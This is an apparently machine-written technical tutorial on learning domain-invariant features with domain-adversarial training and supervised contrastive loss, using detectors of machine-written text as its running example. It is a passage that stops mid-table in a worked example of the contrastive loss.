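# Learning domain-invariant features with adversarial and supervised contrastive training as a defence against distribution shift

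## Distribution shift and the idea of domain-invariant features

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of a model's training data and the distribution of the data it receives in use. It is a common reason why classifiers (models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes) perform well in laboratory tests but fail in use. The usual test doesn't reveal the problem because researchers randomly split one collection of data into a training part and a test part, which therefore resemble each other. Accuracy can be much lower when the test data come from a different collection. In the survey *Domain Generalization*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe an early case from computer vision, in which a classifier recognised people with 99.6% accuracy in one photo collection but only 11.8% in another.

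One family of remedies trains the model so that its features, meaning its internal descriptions of each input, have the same distribution in every data source. The hope is that a classifier built on these features will also work on data from an unseen source. Researchers call such features domain-invariant. They have tried the idea on photographs, machine-written text, forged faces and malware.

### Domains and a running example

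A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one camera or one text generator. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan et al., 2021) formally defines it as a joint probability distribution $p(x, y)$ over inputs $x$ and classes $y$, which determines which inputs are likely and which classes go with them. The model is trained on labelled data from source domains and must work on the target domain.

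The example throughout is a detector of machine-written text. *EAGLE* (Bhattacharjee, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) trains a classifier to sort news articles into human-written and machine-written. Each domain combines articles by one language model with articles by people. There are six language models, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and the news generator GROVER, and the classifier is trained on five of the domains and tested on the sixth. All six models are long obsolete, but the same problem arises with every new release, because the detector has to classify text from the new model using labelled text from older ones.

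Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, trained detectors on the output of seven more recent language models, across four kinds of text and six ways of prompting. Accuracy was near-perfect when the test matched the training conditions, but the accuracy of a detector trained on scientific abstracts fell as low as 57% on news articles, where guessing would give about 50%. Changing the language model generally reduced accuracy less, although detectors trained on text from the Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text from Llama.

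*Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen machine-written text higher than a randomly chosen human one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A RoBERTa-based detector trained on ChatGPT's answers kept an AUROC of 0.976 to 0.993 on text from five language models it had never seen, as long as the answers came from the same collection of questions as its training data. On a different collection, a DeBERTa-based detector dropped to between 0.499 and 0.607. An ELECTRA-based detector stayed above 0.9 there, so the size of the drop also depends on the underlying network.

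In the example, the researcher chooses whether to define domains by generator, kind of text, or prompting style. That choice matters because making features invariant across five generators gives no particular reason to expect them to be invariant across kinds of text, and these results suggest that changes in the kind of text may be the larger difficulty.

### Covariate, label and conditional shift

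A joint distribution factors in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out the usual classification of distribution shifts, which groups them by the factor that changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the detector example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$, the inputs | $p(y \mid x)$ | The training articles cover politics and the later ones sport. For any given article, the chance that a machine wrote it is what it was. |
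| Label shift | $p(y)$, the class proportions | $p(x \mid y)$ | Half the training articles are machine-written, but only one in fifty of those a newspaper receives. |
| Conditional shift | $p(y \mid x)$, the relation between inputs and classes | $p(x)$, in the pure case | In training, only people wrote in a certain dry style. Now the sixth language model uses it too, and the same article has become ambiguous. |

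Authors use different terms for these shifts. Conditional shift is also called "concept shift" and, in Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, "posterior drift". Their standard example is a sentence that one annotator labels offensive and another does not, so the right label for the same input depends on whose judgement counts. Zhou and colleagues, confusingly, use "label shift" for a change in the set of classes itself, which is a separate problem.

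Real shifts are rarely of a single type. Suppose the sixth language model replaces the other five while the human articles and the share of machine text stay the same. Only $p(x \mid \text{machine})$ changes directly, but this alters both $p(x)$ and $p(y \mid x)$. For illustration, let half of all articles be machine-written, and let the dry style account for 10% of human articles and 0.1% of articles by the first five models. An article in that style then has about a 1% chance of being machine-written. If the sixth model uses the style in 10% of its articles, the chance rises to 50%, and a detector that relies only on style can do no better than random guessing on these articles.

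What a remedy can achieve depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, the same rule is right for every domain, and the difficulty is finding it from limited data. Under conditional shift, the best rule for the source domains may be wrong for the target.

### Adaptation and generalization

Methods also differ in the data available for training. In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled data from the source domains and unlabelled data from the target domain. For the detector, the target data would be unlabelled recent articles, some by the sixth language model and some by people. In domain generalization, the learner has labelled data from several source domains and no data from the target domain. The detector would be in this situation if the sixth language model did not exist yet.

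Zhou and colleagues trace the second problem to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues on classifying the cells in blood samples. Each patient's data had its own distribution, and it was impractical to collect and label data from every new patient before making a diagnosis.

With unlabelled target data, as in domain adaptation, training can compare source and target features directly and push them together. Domain generalization methods have no target data, so they can only make the source domains resemble one another and assume that the target will resemble them too. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) states explicitly that every domain generalization method has to make some assumption of this sort. Adversarial feature training was originally a domain adaptation method, but the *EAGLE* detector uses it for domain generalization, training on text from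 five source generators and none from a sixth, the target.

### Ordinary training and its shortcuts

A neural classifier has two parts. The feature extractor $\phi$ turns an input into a vector, and the classifier $w$ turns that vector into a probability for each class, so the whole model is $f(x) = w(\phi(x))$. In the *EAGLE* detector, the feature extractor is RoBERTa, which turns an article into a vector of 768 numbers, and the classifier is a single linear layer.

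The standard measure of error in training is cross-entropy, which for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The training procedure calculates how each parameter affects the loss and adjusts them all slightly to lower it, repeating this many thousands of times.

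Empirical risk minimization, or ERM, applies this to the pooled data from all source domains. If domain $i$ has $n_i$ examples, the average loss of a model $f$ on that domain is

$$R_i(f) = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j}\ell\big(f(x_{ij}),\,y_{ij}\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and the sum runs over the domain's examples. With $N$ domains, ERM looks for the model that minimizes the mean of these averages, $\big(R_1(f) + \dots + R_N(f)\big)/N$. This is the objective that Zhu and colleagues give, and ERM is the baseline against which nearly all the later methods have to prove themselves. The domains enter only through the averaging. If they are all of the same size, one could shuffle the domain labels at random and the objective would not change.

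ERM therefore rewards any feature that lowers the average loss on the source data, including features that only identify the domain. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives a clear example, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from these two. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image helped identify the hospital, but most other regions of the image were sufficient on their own. A rule that ranked patients' pneumonia risk by hospital alone reached an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined data.

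The pneumonia network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart.

Hospitals differ in many ways, so Zech and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because the data there contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, but with all four unbalanced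 groups the network did better on the training hospitals and worse in Indiana.

In the text example, the shortcut can arise without unequal class proportions, because each generator's quirks are themselves evidence that a machine wrote the article. A detector can bring its training loss close to zero by learning five separate sets of quirks, but the sixth language model may share none of them. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues projected the features of a detector trained on pooled data onto a plane, each generator's articles formed a separate cluster, although such plots distort distances and are suggestive at best. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on two public collections, using 30 measurable properties of a text such as vocabulary and readability. The properties that drove the predictions differed markedly between the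 collections, and the detectors performed worse when the kind of text or the generator changed.

### The proposal

Domain-invariant training aims to remove information that identifies the domain from the features while keeping information that identifies the class. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) seek features that predict the class well and have the same, or nearly the same, distribution in every domain. Both properties are necessary, since a feature extractor that maps every input to the same vector is perfectly invariant but useless for classification. In the detector, the features should still separate human from machine articles, but should no longer reveal whether a machine article came from GPT-2 or GROVER. One method uses a domain discriminator, a second classifier that predicts the domain from the features while the feature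 extractor is trained to make it fail. Another uses a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of same-class examples from different domains. If the remaining features are common to machine writing in general, the classifier has a fair chance of recognising articles from the sixth language model.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Learning domain-invariant features is a defence against a change in where the data come from. In computer security, however, "adversarial training" usually refers to a defence against deliberately altered inputs. An attacker outside the system looks for the change that does the most damage, and might swap words in a machine-written article until the detector passes it as human. The developer responds by generating such altered articles, labelling them correctly and training the detector on them as well.

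Ganin and colleagues called their training method "adversarial" because the update to the features works against the domain discriminator, which is used only during training. The method involves no attacker and does not search for the worst possible edit to an input, so resistance to such edits needs its own test. The *EAGLE* detector comes slightly closer to training against an attacker, because it also trains on copies of each article with some words replaced by synonyms. However, these replacements are generic and are not found by searching for words that would fool the detector.

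### How researchers test the idea

A random split of the data cannot measure performance on a new domain. The usual alternative is leave-one-domain-out testing, which *Towards Reliable Domain Generalization* (2023) describes for image collections. Researchers train on all domains but one, test on the one left out, repeat this for each domain, and average the results. With six text generators, this means six training runs. The average can hide large differences between domains. For ordinary training on pooled data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.995, with GPT-2 left out, down to 0.797, with a model by Facebook's research laboratory left out, and the mean of the six is about 0.90. Some studies therefore report the result for the worst domain as well.

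The left-out domain must not influence any decision, including the choice of settings such as the weight of each loss. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that many researchers did not explain how they chose their settings, so they may have used the test data. One way to avoid this is to repeat the leave-one-out procedure within the source domains and keep the settings that do best there.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a detector in use also needs a threshold above which it classifies a text as machine-written. A threshold tuned on five generators can be too high or too low for a sixth, even when the scores still rank the texts well.

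A method with several parts needs an ablation, an experiment that removes parts and measures how performance changes. The *EAGLE* detector combines a domain discriminator with a self-supervised contrastive loss, which matches each article only with an altered copy of itself. With GROVER as the unseen generator, its AUROC is 0.912 with both parts, 0.814 without the discriminator, 0.883 without the contrastive loss, and 0.895 without either. The discriminator therefore raises AUROC by 0.098 when the contrastive loss is present and lowers it by 0.012 when that loss is absent. Removing only one part at a time would not have revealed this difference. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because removing the contrastive loss also removed the classification loss on the altered copies.

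## Training features against a domain discriminator

The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) is the standard network for learning domain-invariant features. Ganin and colleagues based it on a domain adaptation theorem that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2006 and extended in 2010. The theorem gives an upper limit on a classifier's error in the target domain, made up of three quantities. DANN is designed to reduce two of them.

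### The Ben-David bound

Let $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ be the shares of source and target examples that a two-class classifier $h$ gets wrong. Sicilia, Zhao and Hwang (2021), in *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization*, state the bound in this form:

$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) \;+\; \beta .$$

The source error $\epsilon_S(h)$ can be estimated from labelled data. The best joint error $\beta$ is the lowest total of source and target error that any single classifier of the type in use can reach. The divergence $d(S,T)$ compares the inputs of the two domains and needs no labels:

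$$d(S,T) = 2\,\sup_{h,\,h'}\Big|\Pr_S[h(x)\neq h'(x)]-\Pr_T[h(x)\neq h'(x)]\Big| .$$

It finds the pair of classifiers whose rate of disagreement changes most between the domains, and it runs from 0 to 2.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest joint error. When $h$ is wrong on a target example, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $\epsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\epsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target. This rate differs between target and source by at most $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most $\epsilon_S(h)+\epsilon_S(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

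Computing the divergence exactly is usually too hard, but a classifier that separates the domains can be used to estimate a closely related quantity. If the classifier is trained on half of the pooled examples and has error $e$ on the other half, the estimate is $2(1-2e)$. An error of 50% gives 0 and an error of 10% gives 1.6. On Amazon product reviews, Ganin and colleagues found lower values for DANN's features than for the raw text or the features of an ordinary network. They also found that features from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct corrupted inputs, helped transfer between product types even though they made the domains easier to separate than the raw text did. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which only gives an upper bound on the error on the target domain, but it does show that the divergence is an imperfect guide to that error.

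The weak point is $\beta$, which nobody can measure without target labels and which changes as the features change. If training discards information that the target domain needs, $\beta$ grows, but DANN's objective does not reflect the increase. Sicilia and colleagues assume that $\beta$ stays small, although Han Zhao and colleagues proved that it cannot when class proportions differ enough between domains.

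### The objective and one training step

DANN adds a domain discriminator $g$ to the feature extractor $\phi$ and the classifier $w$. Its objective is

$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\max_{g}\;\; L_{\text{class}}(\phi,w)\;-\;\lambda\,L_{\text{dom}}(\phi,g),$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the cross-entropy of the class predictions on labelled source data, $L_{\text{dom}}$ is the cross-entropy of the domain predictions on all the data, and $\lambda$ is the reversal weight. Because of the minus sign, maximizing over $g$ makes the discriminator as accurate as possible, while minimizing over $\phi$ makes the features as uninformative about the domain as possible.

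In the domain adaptation setting, the text detector trains on labelled articles from an old generator's domain and unlabelled recent articles. One training step goes as follows.

1. The program draws a batch of, say, 128 articles, half from each domain, and the feature extractor turns each into a vector.
2. The classifier predicts human or machine for the 64 labelled articles, and the discriminator predicts the domain of all 128. This gives the two losses.
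3. Backpropagation computes how each parameter affects the losses, working backwards from the outputs. Between the discriminator and the feature extractor sits the gradient reversal layer, which left the features unchanged on the way forward and now multiplies the returning gradient by $-\lambda$.
4. Every part takes an ordinary downhill step of size $\mu$ using the gradient that reached it:

$$\theta_\phi \leftarrow \theta_\phi-\mu\Big(\frac{\partial L_{\text{class}}}{\partial\theta_\phi}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial\theta_\phi}\Big),\qquad
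\theta_w \leftarrow \theta_w-\mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{class}}}{\partial\theta_w},\qquad
\theta_g \leftarrow \theta_g-\mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial\theta_g}.$$

The reversal layer is practical because it turns a minimax problem into something that standard training software can run. An earlier paper on the method, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), introduced the version with $\lambda$ inside the layer.

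For example, suppose the feature extractor outputs a single number $z$, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an article is recent as $1/(1+e^{-2z})$. A recent article with $z=0.5$ gets a probability of 0.73. The gradient of the domain loss with respect to $z$ is $-0.54$, so an ordinary step of size 0.1 would raise $z$ to 0.554 and the probability to 0.75. With reversal and $\lambda=1$, the step lowers $z$ to 0.446 and the probability to 0.71. Meanwhile, the discriminator's weight rises from 2 to about 2.013, which makes it slightly better at separating the domains using the features from before the step.

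In their image experiments Ganin and colleagues did not keep $\lambda$ constant. They used

$$\lambda_p=\frac{2}{1+e^{-10p}}-1,$$

where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. The weight is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 at the halfway point. An untrained discriminator's gradients are mostly noise, and the schedule keeps them away from the features early on. The discriminator itself trained at full strength throughout.

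The simplest demonstration of DANN used two interlocking half-moons of points as the source classes and the same shapes, unlabelled and rotated by 35 degrees, as the target. An ordinary network classified the source correctly but misclassified part of the target. DANN classified both correctly, and a discriminator given its hidden-layer features could no longer detect the rotation.

### What the discriminator's loss measures

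In domain generalization, the discriminator has to tell the source domains apart, so with $K$ sources it outputs $K$ probabilities. *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains* (Matsuura and Harada, 2019) uses such a discriminator but obtains the domain labels by clustering the training data instead of taking them as given.

Write $Z$ for the features and $D$ for the domain. The expected loss of any discriminator $g$ splits into three parts:

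$$L_{\text{dom}} = H(D)\;-\;I(Z;D)\;+\;\mathbb{E}_Z\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(D\mid Z)\,\|\,g(Z)\big).$$

$H(D)$ is the entropy of the domain labels, or the uncertainty about the domain before seeing the features. It equals $\ln K$ when all domains are equally frequent. $I(Z;D)$ is the mutual information, or how much the features reduce that uncertainty. The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the discriminator's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative.

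For the best possible discriminator, the last part is zero and the loss is $\ln K - I(Z;D)$. Moyer, Gao and colleagues derive adversarial training from this identity in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018). *Rethinking Domain Generalization* (2023) reaches an equivalent result through the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between several distributions and is zero only when they are all the same. Full invariance therefore corresponds to a loss of $\ln 3$, about 1.10, with three equally frequent domains, and about 1.61 with five. Unequal frequencies lower this figure. If 80% of the data comes from one domain and 10% from each of two others, it is 0.64.

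A real discriminator is never the best possible one, so $\ln K$ minus its observed loss is only a lower bound on the domain information left in the features. Rearranging the identity shows that this difference equals the mutual information minus the discriminator's own inaccuracy. A discriminator that ignores its input and gives each of three domains a probability of one third has a loss of exactly $\ln 3$, whatever the features are. The gradient that reaches the feature extractor also doesn't distinguish between removing domain information and moving it to where the current discriminator can't detect it. Both changes raise the loss, so training rewards both.

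### Discriminators that take account of the class

Matching the overall feature distributions of the two domains can align the wrong classes. Suppose the recent human articles get the features of the old machine articles, and the recent machine articles get those of the old human articles. If each domain is half human and half machine, the two feature distributions coincide, the best discriminator's loss is $\ln 2$, and the detector gets every recent article wrong. In the bound, the divergence is zero and $\beta$ is at its worst.

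*Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (2017) introduced CDAN, a variant that matches the domains class by class. Its discriminator receives every feature multiplied by every predicted class probability, so 768 features and two classes give 1,536 numbers. If an article has a predicted machine probability of 0.9, the machine half of the input is its features times 0.9 and the human half is its features times 0.1. This lets the discriminator apply different weights to the two classes. With 65 classes the input would grow to 49,920 numbers, and *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to shrink the input with a layer of fixed random weights. Implementations often also give less weight to examples with uncertain predictions, as *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical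 shadows* (2026) does.

CDAN has less theoretical support than its description suggests. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) proves that CDAN and DANN have the same objective if their discriminators have unlimited capacity and both domains share one classifier. Because the predicted class is computed from the features, adding it gives the discriminator no new information. In the crossed example above, the predictions are crossed along with the features, so CDAN's discriminator cannot detect the mismatch. Any advantage over DANN must come from making the comparison easier for a discriminator of limited capacity.

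A more direct approach gives each class its own discriminator. The survey *Transfer Adaptation Learning* (2019) reports the argument that a single discriminator aligns the domains overall but ignores their internal structure. The method must still rely on predicted classes in domain adaptation, where the target examples have no labels, but it can use the true labels in domain generalization. *Novel Human-Object Interaction Detection via Adversarial Domain Generalization* (2020) uses them to recognise relations between people and objects, treating the relation as the class and the kind of object as the domain. With unlimited capacity, its discriminator measures the difference between domains within each class, averaged over the classes.

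Using a separate discriminator for each class changes which features the training penalizes. In the chest X-ray data of Zech and colleagues, pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at another, so any feature that detects pneumonia must be distributed differently in the two hospitals. Training against a single discriminator would penalize such a feature, but training against one that compares pneumonia images only with other pneumonia images would not. However, each discriminator is trained only on its own class, so a rare class may provide too few examples to learn from.

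### Aligning source domains without a target

The Ben-David bound contains the divergence between source and target. With no target data, DANN can only reduce the divergences among the sources, and these don't appear in the bound at all. Sicilia and colleagues therefore ask whether the theory still justifies the method. They adapt a bound by Albuquerque and colleagues for sources $P_1,\dots,P_K$ and target $T$:

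$$\epsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\sum_i a_i\,\epsilon_{P_i}(h)\;+\;\sum_i a_i\beta_i\;+\;\tfrac12\max_{i,j}d(P_i,P_j)\;+\;\tfrac12\min_{Q\in\mathcal{O}}d(Q,T).$$

The weights $a_i$ add up to 1, and $\beta_i$ is the lowest joint error for source $i$ and the target. The bound now includes the largest divergence between two sources, which gives some justification for aligning the sources. But it also has a new term, the distance from the target to the nearest distribution in a set $\mathcal{O}$ around the sources. Albuquerque and colleagues took $\mathcal{O}$ to be all mixtures of the sources. Sicilia and colleagues show that $\mathcal{O}$ can also be a larger set, containing every distribution whose divergence from each source is at most the largest divergence between two sources.

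However, the size of this set depends on how different the sources are, so it shrinks as DANN brings them together. This may leave the target further outside the set. In the text example, five generators with very different quirks cover a wide range that may include the sixth, and making their features alike can narrow that range. The bound doesn't determine whether the benefit of aligning the sources outweighs the harm from a smaller set.

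Their remedy, DANNCE (DANN with cooperative examples), is meant to keep the sources varied while aligning them. Before each training step, it picks half of the images at random and alters each with five small gradient steps that make its domain easier for the discriminator to identify. A penalty discourages alterations that change the class prediction. Ordinary DANN training then runs on the mix of altered and unaltered images. The table gives the average accuracy on the image style left out of training. PACS and OfficeHome each contain four styles, with 7 classes in PACS and 65 in OfficeHome.

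| Data and network | ERM | DANN | DANNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, AlexNet | 71.9% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 78.7% | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| OfficeHome, ResNet-18 | 65.3% | 65.6% | 65.8% |

DANNCE adds 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points to DANN's accuracy, averaged over three runs. The gains are consistent but small, and on photographs in PACS with ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.7%. The gap between ERM and DANN is not due to the discriminator alone, since this version of DANN also included a loss that favours confident class predictions. Sicilia and colleagues show that the discriminator's loss is generally lower with DANNCE later in training, which they present as evidence that DANNCE keeps the sources more varied. That fits their account, but the loss also depends on how good the discriminator is.

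### How training fails

DANN's discriminator is trained on features that change at every step. If it is too small or learns too slowly, its gradients remove only the domain information it can currently detect. Moyer and colleagues blame this for much of the poor performance of adversarial methods and suggest training the discriminator for longer. Ganin and colleagues also say that the discriminator should be able to represent at least every rule that the class predictor can, because otherwise the link to the bound is lost.

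A discriminator that separates the domains too well gives the features almost no gradient, because its loss is almost flat when it assigns nearly 100% probability to the correct domain. In the single-number example above, the size of the gradient was 0.54 at a probability of 0.73, and it would be 0.002 at 0.999. Ganin and colleagues note that this can happen early in training if the domains are very different, and that replacing the features' part of the loss with a steeper one avoids it.

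The two networks can also cycle instead of converging. Suppose a feature is $+1$ in one domain and $-1$ in the other, and the discriminator has learned this. The feature extractor can raise the domain loss by swapping the signs. The discriminator then learns the new signs, the feature extractor swaps them back, and the cycle repeats. The discriminator's average accuracy may be close to chance even though the feature identifies the domain perfectly at every moment. Single examples can also disturb training. *Domain-adversarial training of multi-speaker TTS* (2020), on speech synthesis, notes that an outlier can send back a very large reversed gradient, and describes capping the gradient's size as a remedy.

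The most complete failure is collapse, in which the features become the same for every input. With balanced classes and domains, the objective prefers this outcome whenever

$$\lambda\,(\ln K-L_{\text{dom}})\;>\;\ln C-L_{\text{class}},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. The left side is the domain information visible to the discriminator, multiplied by the reversal weight, and the right side is what the features contribute to classification. If informative features lower the class loss by 0.10 and leave 0.03 of visible domain information, collapse becomes the better solution once $\lambda$ exceeds about 3.3.

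Elazar and Goldberg (2018) had a similar problem in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks to predict the sentiment of tweets while removing information about the author's race. With $\lambda$ at 5, sentiment accuracy stayed at 50%, which is chance. With five discriminators, accuracy stayed at 50% for five passes through the data before rising, and with ten the network never learned the task. Matching several source domains can cause a milder version of the problem, because it tends to push features towards the boundary between classes, where predictions are uncertain. Matsuura and Harada added the loss that favours confident predictions for this reason.

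### Recovering the removed information with fresh probes

Chance-level accuracy from the discriminator does not settle whether the features still contain the supposedly removed attribute. A direct test is to freeze the feature extractor after training and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the features. The probe learns from fixed features, whereas the discriminator had to learn while the features kept changing.

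Elazar and Goldberg did this with about 160,000 training tweets per experiment, balanced so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their race labels came from an automatic classification based on dialect and location, so they are only a proxy for race. The second task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. By the end of training, the discriminators were about 50% accurate in every case.

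| Task | Attribute removed | Probe accuracy, no adversarial training | Probe accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

For sentiment and race, the discriminator's accuracy was 49.0%, while the probe, with the same architecture and data, reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in adversarial training, the probe reached 59.7%. So adversarial training removed more than half of the probe's excess accuracy over chance in the sentiment case, but rather little for gender and age. Larger discriminators, other values of $\lambda$ and groups of discriminators helped in some cases, but none stopped probes from recovering the attributes. Probes also recovered them from the training tweets, so overfitting wasn't the explanation.

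The discriminator's loss would have been a poor warning here. For a balanced attribute with two values, a probe can reach 56% accuracy when the features contain as little as 0.007 nats of mutual information with the attribute. The best possible discriminator could then have a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 under full invariance, and the difference would be too small to notice on a training curve.

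Moyer and colleagues found a much larger leak in the Adult dataset of 45,222 census records, where the task was to predict a person's financial status without using gender. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 67.5% of the time, but a probe predicted gender from adversarially trained features with 88.8% accuracy, even though the discriminator used in training had predicted it badly. The exact figure calls for some caution, because Moyer and colleagues were proposing a rival method and could not reproduce the lower leakage that the adversarial method's inventors had reported. With features from the rival method, which penalizes mutual information without a discriminator, accuracy was still 77.6%.

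Newer work still cites the discriminator's loss as evidence of invariance. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, used a DANN to predict the age of mice from gene activity while removing information about other attributes of the samples from the features. The discriminator's loss rose and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that the features no longer revealed those attributes. A rising loss can't establish that, and Paul and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that such features may still leak information even after stronger adversarial training.

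A probe's failure to recover information from features is weaker evidence than a success, because a different probe might recover it. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that a linear classifier with more than two outputs can recover information from features even when linear classifiers with two outputs cannot. Moyer and colleagues accordingly tried probes with zero to three hidden layers.

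Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) raise another objection to probes in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*: information can be present in the features without affecting the predictions. A successful probe refutes the claim of invariance, but showing that the classifier relies on the leaked information takes a separate test. For this test, they measured accuracy on examples where the usual association between class and attribute is reversed, and compared it with that of a classifier trained without the association.

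Their results for adversarial training are no better. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, where negation words usually accompany contradiction, it reduced the classifier's reliance on negation but did not eliminate it. On two collections of tweets it made no significant difference. In one experiment, adversarial training caused a classifier that had not relied on negation to start doing so. They also prove, for linear models on fixed features, that the discriminator can be equally accurate on two sets of features when only one is free of the unwanted attribute, and that training can produce the other set because it separates the classes by a wider margin.

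Correlation between class and attribute makes the discriminator's accuracy even harder to interpret. If negation and contradiction go together in 80% of examples, a discriminator can predict negation 80% of the time from features that contain only the class. An accuracy of 80% therefore doesn't show whether the features also contain some information about negation. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this problem by balancing their data, which is rarely possible with real domains.

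### Why overlapping t-SNE plots are not proof

Many papers support a claim of invariance with a t-SNE plot, which places high-dimensional feature vectors on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Each point is coloured by its domain. Ganin and colleagues show such plots before and after adaptation, and report that greater overlap between the domains was associated with better accuracy on the target.

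Two domains can overlap in a two-dimensional plot and still be separable in the original feature space. For example, suppose features have 768 coordinates, of which 767 have a variance of 1 and are independent of the domain, while the last is $+0.1$ in one domain and $-0.1$ in the other. The squared distance between two random examples is about 1,534, and a difference in domain adds only 0.04. Neighbours are therefore mixed almost perfectly, and the plot shows a single cloud containing both domains. However, a probe that reads the last coordinate identifies the domain every time, and the mutual information between the features and the domain is at its maximum of $\ln 2$.

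Moyer and colleagues used t-SNE to plot each method's features for 1,000 census records. The adversarially trained features had regions containing only the less common gender. The features from their own method had no such regions and looked well mixed, but a probe recovered gender from them with 77.6% accuracy.

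## The supervised contrastive loss across domains

The supervised contrastive loss pulls together the features of examples with the same class label and pushes apart those of examples with different labels. It compares individual examples, whereas a domain discriminator compares whole domains, and it doesn't need a second network that must be updated as the features change. If a batch contains machine-written articles by both GPT-2 and GROVER, the loss pulls their features together, which tends to remove the differences between the two generators. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak et al., 2020) introduced the standard version as an alternative to cross-entropy for ordinary image classification, not as a remedy for distribution shift.

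### The loss

Training starts from a batch of $N$ labelled examples. The program makes two randomly altered copies of each, for instance by cropping an image or replacing words in an article, so the loss works on $2N$ examples. The feature extractor turns each one into a vector, and a small network called the projection head maps that vector to a shorter one. Khosla and colleagues used 2,048 numbers for the features and 128 for the head's output, which they then scaled to length 1. If $z_i$ is the scaled output for example $i$, the dot product $s_{ij}=z_i\cdot z_j$ is the cosine similarity of examples $i$ and $j$, which runs from $-1$ for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

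Each example takes a turn as the anchor. The set $A(i)$ contains all the other examples in the batch. The positives $P(i)$ are those with the anchor's label, including its own altered copy, and the rest are negatives. The loss for anchor $i$ is

$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log P_{ip},\qquad P_{ia}=\frac{\exp(s_{ia}/\tau)}{\sum_{b\in A(i)}\exp(s_{ib}/\tau)},$$

where $|P(i)|$ is the number of positives and $\tau$ is the temperature, a positive number that controls how much differences in similarity matter. $P_{ia}$ is example $a$'s share of a total to which every example except the anchor contributes, and the contribution grows exponentially with similarity to the anchor. Domain labels do not appear anywhere in the formula.

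After this training, Khosla and colleagues discarded the projection head, froze the feature extractor and trained a linear classifier on its features with cross-entropy. They reached 78.7% accuracy with a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with 78.2% for cross-entropy alone. Most of the domain generalization systems below instead train the classifier while minimising the contrastive loss.

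### One anchor worked through

As a small example, suppose the anchor is a GPT-2 article, the temperature is 0.1, and the batch contains three other articles.

| Other article | Similarity $s$ | $\exp(s/0.1)$ | Share of the total | Loss term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
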